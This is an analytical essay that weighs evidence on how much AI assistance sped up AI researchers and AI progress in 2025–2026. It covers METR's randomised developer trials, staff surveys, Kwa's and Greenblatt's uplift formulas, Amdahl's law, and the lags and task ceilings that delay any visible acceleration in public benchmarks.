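*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-designed evidence, a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The sixteen participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. Each listed real tasks from their project, such as bug reports and requested features, which took about two hours on average. For every task, the developer predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.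 They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

The coin flip matters because developers would otherwise use AI where they expect it to help, and those tasks may be easier to begin with. It also matters that the developers defined each task before the coin flip. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes and found gains of 14 to 51 per cent. But those counts can rise without more work getting done, because a developer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing or split one change into several.

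The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Economists had predicted a 39 per cent cut and machine-learning experts a 38 per cent cut.

To find out why, METR's staff labelled what the developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues also found signs that AI helped least where the developers knew the code best, and that it lacked the unwritten knowledge of long-standing contributors.

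The result depends on the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and Becker and colleagues say that AI may well speed up people who start a small project or work in unfamiliar code. AI researchers maintain large, delicate training systems, but they also write short scripts for experiments that nobody will run again. So the trial does not show that AI slowed AI researchers down in early 2025, and with sixteen people and a confidence interval that almost touches zero, it would not show this even if the setting matched. It does make a large speed-up for expert programmers at that time hard to believe, whatever they reported. Google had said the year before that AI generated over a quarter of its new code, and the trial shows that such a figure is compatible with no gain in productivity.

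### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), whereas the original group in the first trial had taken 19 per cent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the same data and estimates a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

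If these figures were accurate, the reply from weak AI would remain plausible through the end of 2025. But METR thinks they are too low, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, which paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because the coin flip might have forced them to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

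A hypothetical example shows how much of the speed-up this could hide. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment finds a saving of 10 per cent. The real saving is 26 per cent, because all ten tasks take 74 hours instead of 100. METR believes the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but those are the developers who use AI most and the tasks on which it helps most.

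One developer also completed none of the tasks on which the study forbade AI, and some found their hours hard to report because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. The method that gave the clearest answer in early 2025 had stopped working because people had come to value the tools. That is some evidence of a change, although the first trial shows that people can value a tool that slows them down.

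### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI helped them. The survey measured speed, which compares how long a person's tasks take with and without AI, separately from value, which is how much more useful work the person delivers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the medians for the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

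METR explains the gap with an example. Someone uses AI for four hours of a forty-hour week to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. By the measure of speed, they have done 3.9 weeks' work in one week (0.9 + 30 × 0.1). But they would never have spent three weeks on that website, and it adds little to their main project. AI makes some tasks so quick that people begin to do them, and counting the hours those tasks would have taken by hand inflates the measured speed-up.

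Asked the same question about each date, the median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. The randomised trial was under way in March 2025. Developers in that trial believed that AI made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at about 0.84 times the speed they would have reached without AI. If people still overrated their speed by the same proportion, a reported uplift of 2 would be a real one of about 1.3. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed that size, but METR still warns that such self-reports can be quite unreliable.

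METR gives further reasons for caution. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Its own staff, who know the earlier results best, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

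### Figures from inside the AI companies

None of this evidence comes from staff at the leading AI companies, whose productivity matters most. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their own staff, but each measures something different.

Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on even without AI, which should exclude work like the website above. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call fourfold "very likely to be an overestimate".

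The claim that Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merges is about authorship. The count is careful, since the company credits Claude only with lines it can trace to Claude, and managers who include scripts and experimental code put the share at 90 per cent or more. But neither percentage measures the time saved, because an engineer who spends the morning explaining a change to Claude and the afternoon checking the result has still spent a day on it.

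Other figures measure how well Claude reaches a goal that a person has set. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and the ideal result in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computation. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. Both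 tests show that AI can do certain kinds of research very well, but not how much of a researcher's week is spent on them.

Choosing what to do next is the harder part to automate. Anthropic took 129 sessions in which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent by April 2026. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, so any competent colleague might also have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise over five months is therefore more informative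 than either win rate alone.

The broadest figure is the share of all research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports from Anthropic's data that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If these tasks now took no human time and every other task took as long as before, Anthropic's researchers would need 74 hours for what used to take 100, an uplift of about 1.35. The actual uplift could be lower, because supervision takes some time, or higher, because Claude also helps with the other tasks. The share of work that AI leads therefore does not measure the uplift, but its growth within half a year is striking.

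OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Having to intervene reduces the time a person saves, though the saving may still be large.

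Cunningham and colleagues cite a less noticed figure that OpenAI published in July 2026. Over the previous six months, the share of the company's research computation used to run its models as internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold. This doesn't measure results, although a company short of chips would hardly devote so much computation to something useless. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it was at most 1 per cent at the beginning of 2026, and probably far less. So until this year, coding assistants used almost none of the research computation at one of the two or three leading companies.

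### From eight times the code to research

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer is the most quoted of these figures and the easiest to misread. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR who stresses that some of his colleagues disagree, has worked out what it would imply for uplift. He assumes that researchers spent half of their time on code before AI and the other half on everything else, such as thinking, reading and writing. In the simplest economic model with two inputs, known as Cobb–Douglas, the uplift is

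U = M^β

where M is the factor by which code output has grown and β is the share of time that went into code. With M = 8 and β = 0.5 the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This model fixes how well extra code can substitute for other inputs, so Kwa tried other assumptions. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers cut their coding time from half of their week to about 17 per cent, so they must write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. That frees many hours for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If it is a good substitute, researchers spend 83 per cent of their time on code and write it only 4.8 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.91. When code output has risen about eightfold, the effects of weaker substitution and faster coding nearly cancel, so the uplift barely depends on an assumption that economists usually find hard to settle.

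The estimate depends on β, which Kwa set at a half, roughly the median of the opinions he collected. If code took only 30 per cent of researchers' time, the same formula gives 1.9. The estimate also depends on whether a line of code today is worth as much as a line in 2024, and Kwa discusses several reasons why it may not be.

AI may speed up unimportant code much more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, his estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote 47 per cent more code per hour of expected work while taking longer to finish. Using data from ten of those developers, Kwa roughly estimates that AI makes code 1.83 times as long. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.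 Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for watching long-running agents, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Researchers may also spend more time on code than is good for their research because it has become fun.

After considering these effects, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. He thinks it could be below 2 only if one or more of the effects were very large and AI helped little outside coding. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

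Evidence on finished software points to a lower figure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. If the largest rise in activity can be paired with the rise in releases, 2.8 times the code led to 1.3 times the output. In Kwa's formula that corresponds to a β of about a quarter, so an eightfold rise in code would mean an uplift of about 1.7. This is a rough comparison, because a release is not a research result and ordinary software firms are not AI laboratories. Unlike the Anthropic figures, though, it is based on output that people outside the company can see.

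In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research more directly by giving agents the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases prove little about how often this happens, but they show that a project can have all of its code and still lack a finding that an expert would accept. A measure of merged code would count such a project as a success.

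Extra code also creates work for people. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change, but it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

### When a speed-up could first have shown

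The evidence does not agree on the size of the uplift, but it agrees fairly well on the timing. Cunningham and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, estimates of the gain for engineers were not conclusively above zero. At the end of 2025 a small gain was likely. Anthropic's own data then rise steeply. Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, which was 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, so in November 2025 it had failed at nearly three quarters of them. (Another copy of Claude did the judging.)

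The table gives rough speed-up estimates for each quarter, calculated by applying Kwa's simple formula to the merged-code figures he takes from Anthropic's chart. The first estimate counts every line in full, and the second divides the number of lines by his factor for wordiness.

| Quarter | Code per person, against 2021–2024 | Uplift, all lines counted | Uplift, adjusted for wordiness |
|---|---|---|---|
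| October–December 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Using the same factor for all three quarters is reasonable, because Kwa doubts that the newest models are much wordier than those of late 2025. If code took less than half of researchers' time, all the estimates are too high. Under any of these assumptions, the largest change falls between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's use of computation for coding agents began to rise at about the same time. This timing also fits METR's suspicion that other causes played a large part in Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025, since the company's researchers were then getting only modest help from AI.

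So the reply from weak AI works well for the past. AI gave researchers little or no uplift up to the middle of 2025, and both sides of the dispute should have expected a straight trend until then. The years from 2019 to 2025 are weak evidence that AI help does not accelerate AI research, because there was hardly any help in those years.

The problem with replying that the really useful models arrived only recently is that defenders of an intelligence explosion could say so every year. In March 2025 many developers already believed that the tools had become good enough. To be more than an excuse, the reply needs a fixed date for when the models became useful. The evidence puts that date at about the turn of 2026 for the leading companies, and later for anyone without access to their newest models. From then on AI has had a real chance to change the trend, so the lack of a speed-up begins to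 count against those who expect a strong feedback loop.

By late November 2026 that period had lasted about eleven months. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, time horizons would have doubled about 2.75 times. If AI help had made progress 1.3 times as fast throughout, they would have doubled about 3.6 times and would now be about 1.8 times as long as on the old trend. For comparison, METR's change of tasks in January 2026 alone lengthened its estimate for GPT-5 by a factor of nearly 1.6.

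## How much should that help speed up AI progress?

A missing speed-up is evidence against an explosion only if we know how large a speed-up to expect. Estimates of labour uplift for Anthropic's researchers in the first half of 2026 range from about 1.55 to 4. AI progress should speed up by less than that, because it also depends on computation. The uplift also grows slowly until AI can do nearly all of the work.

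### Amdahl's law

Lambert used Amdahl's law to argue that a researcher gains little from a very large team of agents. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 to work out how much faster a program runs on many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who hand the routine parts of a job to AI agents and do the novel parts themselves. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as ever, then

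speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As AI gets faster, f/s shrinks towards zero. If AI needs no time at all for its share, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the work AI does (f) | Hours of human work left per 100 | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time | Speed-up if AI works ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |

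Suppose AI takes over another 10 per cent of the original work every year and does its share instantly. The work goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, the step from 98 to 99 per cent raises the speed-up from 50 times to 100 times, a bigger gain than all the earlier automation produced. The curve has no jumps, but most of the speed-up comes at the end. So someone can believe that automation's effect grows smoothly and that full automation would be explosive, and still expect research labour only to double by the halfway point.

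The formula assumes that research needs its ingredients in fixed proportions, but researchers can make up for some shortages, for example by trying ten versions of an idea when they have no time to work out which is best. Kwa shows that fixed proportions cannot be right for code. If researchers spent half their time on code and needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, even instant coding would only double the output of both. Merged code at Anthropic has risen by much more than that, even after Kwa's correction for wordiness. Some of the extra code may be nearly useless, but he concludes that code can replace other work to a fair degree.

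Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a version of the limit that allows for such replacement. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, research can go faster by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed and the limit is Amdahl's. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, automating half the tasks allows a speed-up of up to 5.9, and automating 90 per cent allows one of more than 350. Research would come close to these limits only with a practically unlimited supply of AI workers. The curve is higher than Amdahl's, but it also rises most steeply at the end.

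People who doubt a fast takeoff often cite Amdahl's law, because a single task that AI cannot do holds up all the others. In the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant replies that the milestones in AI 2027 already allow for this. The scenario's "superhuman coder", for instance, has to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including the one that AI finds hardest. On this view, Amdahl's law is a reason to expect the milestone later, but it does not reduce the speed-up that follows.

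### From labour uplift to progress

Researchers who work twice as fast do not make AI progress twice as fast, since they still have to test their ideas on the same chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, contains a simple formula for this:

progress multiplier = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

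The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help. The exponents sum to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. AI help with research raises only the first input, so a fourfold uplift speeds up algorithmic progress about 2.15 times.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress, because some of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall progress to algorithms and one third to training compute. A fourfold uplift makes algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

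He also defines the uplift more strictly than most surveys do. It is how many times faster every employee would have to work without any AI, in everything including meetings, thinking and writing, for the company to be as well off as it is with its AI tools. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less than a fourfold uplift in this sense. Part of the reason is that two research teams that repeat each other's work still produce only one new idea (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). To the extent that AI help resembles a larger staff more than a faster one, the formula gives too high an estimate.

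Greenblatt thinks a fourfold uplift at Anthropic is very unlikely. He guesses that the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview is about 1.55, or about 1.75 for engineering work alone, though he calls this guess imprecise. The 1.55 figure is the outside estimate that Todd rounded to 1.6. His speed-up of 1.2 is for the overall pace of AI progress, while the multiplier for algorithmic progress alone is about 1.3.

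The table applies Greenblatt's formula to several estimates of uplift. He is unsure of the exponent on labour and finds both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, so the last column shows results for each.

| Labour uplift | Source of the figure | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Overall progress with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 to 1.2 |
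| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate for spring 2026 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| 5.3 | Uplift that would double the overall pace | 2.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 to 2.5 |

At an uplift of 1.55, progress speeds up by between a tenth and a quarter depending on the exponent, so the choice of exponent hardly matters. At an uplift of 4, the exponent determines whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold of a doubled pace of progress. How far labour can replace compute therefore matters more as AI improves.

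Kwa uses the same exponents but leaves out the progress that comes from larger training runs. On that basis, the pace doubles at an uplift of about 3.5. He does not find this reassuring, because Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, while the company's compute also keeps growing. If compute grew eightfold over two years and the uplift reached 3.5, total research effort on algorithms would be about five times as large by the time Anthropic reached its threshold.

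In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives compute as one reason the fourfold uplift does not double the pace of progress, since promising ideas still need testing at scale. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or different, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified.

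Anthropic also estimates that doubling the pace of progress through higher productivity would take an uplift about ten times the one it observes, or about 40. Greenblatt doubts this. He expects a doubling at an uplift of around 5, and he understands that the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, puts it at around 8. In his formula, a fortyfold uplift would only double the overall pace if the exponent on labour were about 0.25, which is below the range he finds plausible. He allows that the numbers could be reconciled if the survey mostly captures staff's enthusiasm, because a reported uplift of 40 might then correspond to a much smaller real one. But in that case the reported fourfold uplift would also overstate the real one.

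All of these multipliers describe the pace when the help first arrives. Because ideas get harder to find, a company that moves faster uses up the easy ones sooner, so a constant uplift raises the growth rate at first but the effect fades. Relatedly, Anthropic says that doubling the pace would take far more than doubling headcount or hourly productivity.

### What a fourfold uplift would imply

Greenblatt wrote his post because Anthropic's fourfold figure, taken literally, would greatly change his forecasts. His median forecast for an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all of a company's coding, is about four years. If he believed the fourfold uplift was real, he would cut that to about 1.3 years, and he would cut his median for AI that matches human researchers across AI research from five years to about 2.5.

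Almost all of this change comes from inferring that today's models must be closer to full automation than he had thought if they already help that much. Very little comes from the faster pace itself. Likewise, someone who learns that the real uplift is small should conclude that full automation is further away, but a small uplift is little evidence of how fast progress would go once AI got there. It therefore fits the mildest version of the sceptical argument, that an explosion is not imminent, better than the claim that one will never come.

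Greenblatt also criticises one of Anthropic's reasons for not worrying about Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that even if AI help had caused the jump in capability, the help would have come from earlier models, so the jump could not show that Mythos itself speeds up research dramatically. He thinks this gets the inference backwards. If weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more. (Anthropic also said that the main advances behind the jump came from people who had little help from AI.)

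Greenblatt's earlier post for Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, set out in late 2025 what to expect before an imminent explosion. Anthropic was predicting AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by early 2027, which Greenblatt thought about 6 per cent likely. He worked backwards from that prediction, assuming fairly smooth progress. For the prediction to come true on this schedule, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September, and would fully automate their work by December. Agents would also succeed most of the time on day-long engineering tasks by March, two-week tasks by June and tasks of many months by September.

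Greenblatt's later figure of 1.75 for engineering work with Mythos Preview is almost exactly what this schedule required for that spring. The agents themselves were much further behind, since in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, while the schedule had called for success on most two-week engineering tasks four months earlier. The lack of a dramatic speed-up by late 2026 therefore counts strongly against this particular forecast, which predicted one by then. Greenblatt himself thought AI could speed up engineering considerably before the overall pace changed much, and that a large overall speed-up would come only once AI was more capable.

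### The expected speed-up in points and months

To see how a progress multiplier would show up on a chart, one needs to know how fast effective compute grows. This is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues collect the usual estimates. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. With training compute growing 4.5-fold, a year without AI help would bring

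6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 9.8 + 7.1 = 16.9 points

This is a little above the 14 to 16 points a year that the best models have gained since 2024, so the inputs are roughly right.

AI help with research speeds up the part of progress that comes from algorithms, which is 7.1 points a year. A multiplier of 1.2 adds a fifth of that, or about 1.4 points a year, and makes total progress about 8 per cent faster. If the growth of time horizons speeds up in the same proportion, a doubling time of four months falls to about 3.7 months. A multiplier of 2 adds the full 7.1 points and, on the same assumption, cuts the doubling time to about 2.8 months.

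The table repeats the calculation for a tenfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. The second column gives the labour uplift that would produce each multiplier in Greenblatt's formula.

| Progress multiplier | Labour uplift needed | Extra ECI points a year (algorithms improve threefold) | Doubling time | Extra ECI points a year (algorithms improve tenfold) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
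| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 months | 0 | 4 months |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 months | 3.0 | 3.6 months |
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 months | 4.5 | 3.4 months |
| 1.7 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 months | 10.5 | 2.8 months |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 2.8 months | 15.0 | 2.5 months |

The calculation starts from the measured doubling time of about four months. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling, 16.9 points a year would give a starting point of 3.5 months instead, but the proportional changes would be the same.

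The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from early 2026, lists three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch found that the compute needed for a fixed result halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold gain a year, and a study of open-model prices found a threefold gain a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind Epoch's index, gives somewhat higher rates. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale, and 2.5-fold at the largest scale, to 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The tenfold estimate, from February 2026, is the newest of these. Tadepalli also finds that sources differ by a factor of ten on this input, more than on any other in his model.

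Combined with the other inputs, the tenfold figure would imply a gain of almost 25 points a year, and no version of the index has risen that fast. Either algorithms improve more slowly than the tenfold figure implies, or training compute has grown more slowly than assumed, or an extra unit of effective compute now adds fewer points. If the best models gain 15 points a year and algorithms account for 60 per cent of that, as the tenfold figure implies, then a multiplier of 1.2 adds about 1.8 points a year instead of 3. This correction doesn't change the doubling times in the table, which depend only on the share of progress that comes from algorithms.

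The figure for training compute is also old, because companies have published little about their models since 2024. Kwa says that compute now triples every year. If training compute and algorithms both grow threefold a year, the index should rise about 14.3 points a year, close to Epoch's latest estimate of 14. Algorithms then account for half of the progress, and a multiplier of 1.3 on algorithmic progress would shorten the doubling time from four months to about 3.5. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of the progress to algorithms, which is why he and Todd arrive at a slightly larger effect. They find that overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast, which would shorten the doubling time to about 3.3 months.

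With a labour uplift of about 1.6, these inputs all give a doubling time of 3.3 to 3.6 months. The expected gain on the index is about two extra points a year, which is no larger than the gap between Epoch's latest estimate of the trend and OpenAI's.

Even this may be too much to expect, because the 2025 trend may already have included some help from AI. Greenblatt's formula converts the uplifts that technical workers reported to METR for March 2025 and March 2026 into overall speed-ups of 1.1x and 1.3x. A chart comparing the two dates would show only a rise of about a fifth, though the total effect of AI by then was nearly a third. Both speed-up estimates are probably too high, as are the self-reports behind them.

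METR's November estimate for Anthropic implies a much larger effect, with AI alone raising the overall pace about 1.7 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would require an uplift of about 3.7, which is far above his own guess for the spring and close to what Anthropic's staff reported. The uplift may well have grown since the spring, because Anthropic now works with better models than Mythos Preview. But METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models, implies that AI has raised the pace only about 1.3 times, which would require an uplift of about 2. The two estimates have very different implications for how close AI is to automating the research, and Greenblatt considers the true uplift one of the most useful things an AI company could measure.

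Todd's comparison with the AI Futures Project's model shows that someone who believes in a fast takeoff might expect little speed-up at this stage. In the model's default version, takeoff comes about two years after AI has made overall progress 1.2 times as fast. A forecaster who trusted the model in spring 2026 and accepted Greenblatt's estimate of the uplift would have expected doubling times to have fallen by less than a month.

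## Would the available measures show a speed-up in time?

A change of less than a month in the doubling time is hard to see on any chart, and the public charts lag behind the research. When researchers start working faster, outsiders cannot measure the difference until a company has trained, tested and released a model that contains the results. Defenders of a fast takeoff can therefore reply that the speed-up exists but hasn't shown up yet. This delay can hide even a large speed-up if it is recent, while noise in the measures can hide only a small one, though for years.

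### From a faster researcher to a public score

Suppose a better coding agent lets a company's researchers get much more done starting in January. They try more ideas, but they still have to test each one before using it in a training run. Testing might take one to two months, though this is a guess because companies publish almost nothing about it. The training run adds weeks or months. Improvements to post-training can arrive sooner, because developers can apply them to a model that has already finished pretraining.

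The wait between training and release is better documented. The first of the three internal models that Anthropic had not released by early November had finished training in July, more than three months earlier, according to The Indian Express. During this wait, companies test the model for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and sometimes let outsiders examine it. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and published its summary on the day of the release.

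Some models are never released. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That was two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra, and the public record shows none of what OpenAI's researchers achieved in between.

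Independent evaluation comes last. METR runs about a thousand attempts per model, repeats those that broke, and has people check suspicious successes. This takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the page's update log shows it often takes longer. METR published a score for Claude Opus 4.6 about two weeks after its release, but took eight weeks for GPT-5.2 and eleven for Gemini 3 Pro. It listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models with no score.

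| Stage | Rough length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and experiments | 1 to 2 months | guess |
| Training run | 1 to 3 months | usual length of large runs |
| Testing and release | 2 weeks to 4 months | Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's internal models |
| Independent score | 2 to 11 weeks | METR's update log |
| Total | 3 months to almost a year | |

The middle of this range is about seven months, so the real uplift that AI began to give researchers at the leading companies around the turn of 2026 would have reached public scores only around August. By late November, those scores would reflect about four months of faster progress, although the researchers had been working faster for eleven. If progress in those four months was 1.3 times as fast as before, time horizons would be only about 23 per cent longer than on the old trend.

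The delay before research gains appear in public scores hides more when the uplift from AI is growing. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure of 12 is hard to believe, because people have judged their own speed badly in experiments. But if the gain is growing this fast, public scores reflect research done with much weaker help than researchers have today. A takeoff that lasted only a few months could be well under way before those scores moved, so a straight public trend is weak evidence against the fastest scenarios.

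### The ceiling on METR's tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. Very few tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, METR has to estimate its horizon by extending a curve into a range with hardly any data.

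METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded task set "nearly saturated". In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers almost eleven months of progress. The shortage of tasks also affected earlier models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell, contained only 14 tasks. A company could lengthen its model's measured horizon, perhaps by accident, by training on similar problems.

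The choice of statistical method matters too. METR assumes that a model's success rate on a task of length t is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty on large values of β that METR later judged to be a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. METR (2026) reports that removing it cut recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less. A cut of 20 per cent is worth about 1.3 months of progress, and because it fell mainly on the newest models, it also made the trend less steep.

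METR's analyst then tried other reasonable methods on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public gave 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people need gave 7 hours 38 minutes, and doing both gave 5 hours 20 minutes. He also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better, because the curve could now be steeper.

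These estimates mostly stay within METR's published intervals, and applying one method to all models removes some of the error. But the newest model is closest to the edge of the task set, so its estimate depends most on the method. A new acceleration would appear in the estimates for the newest models.

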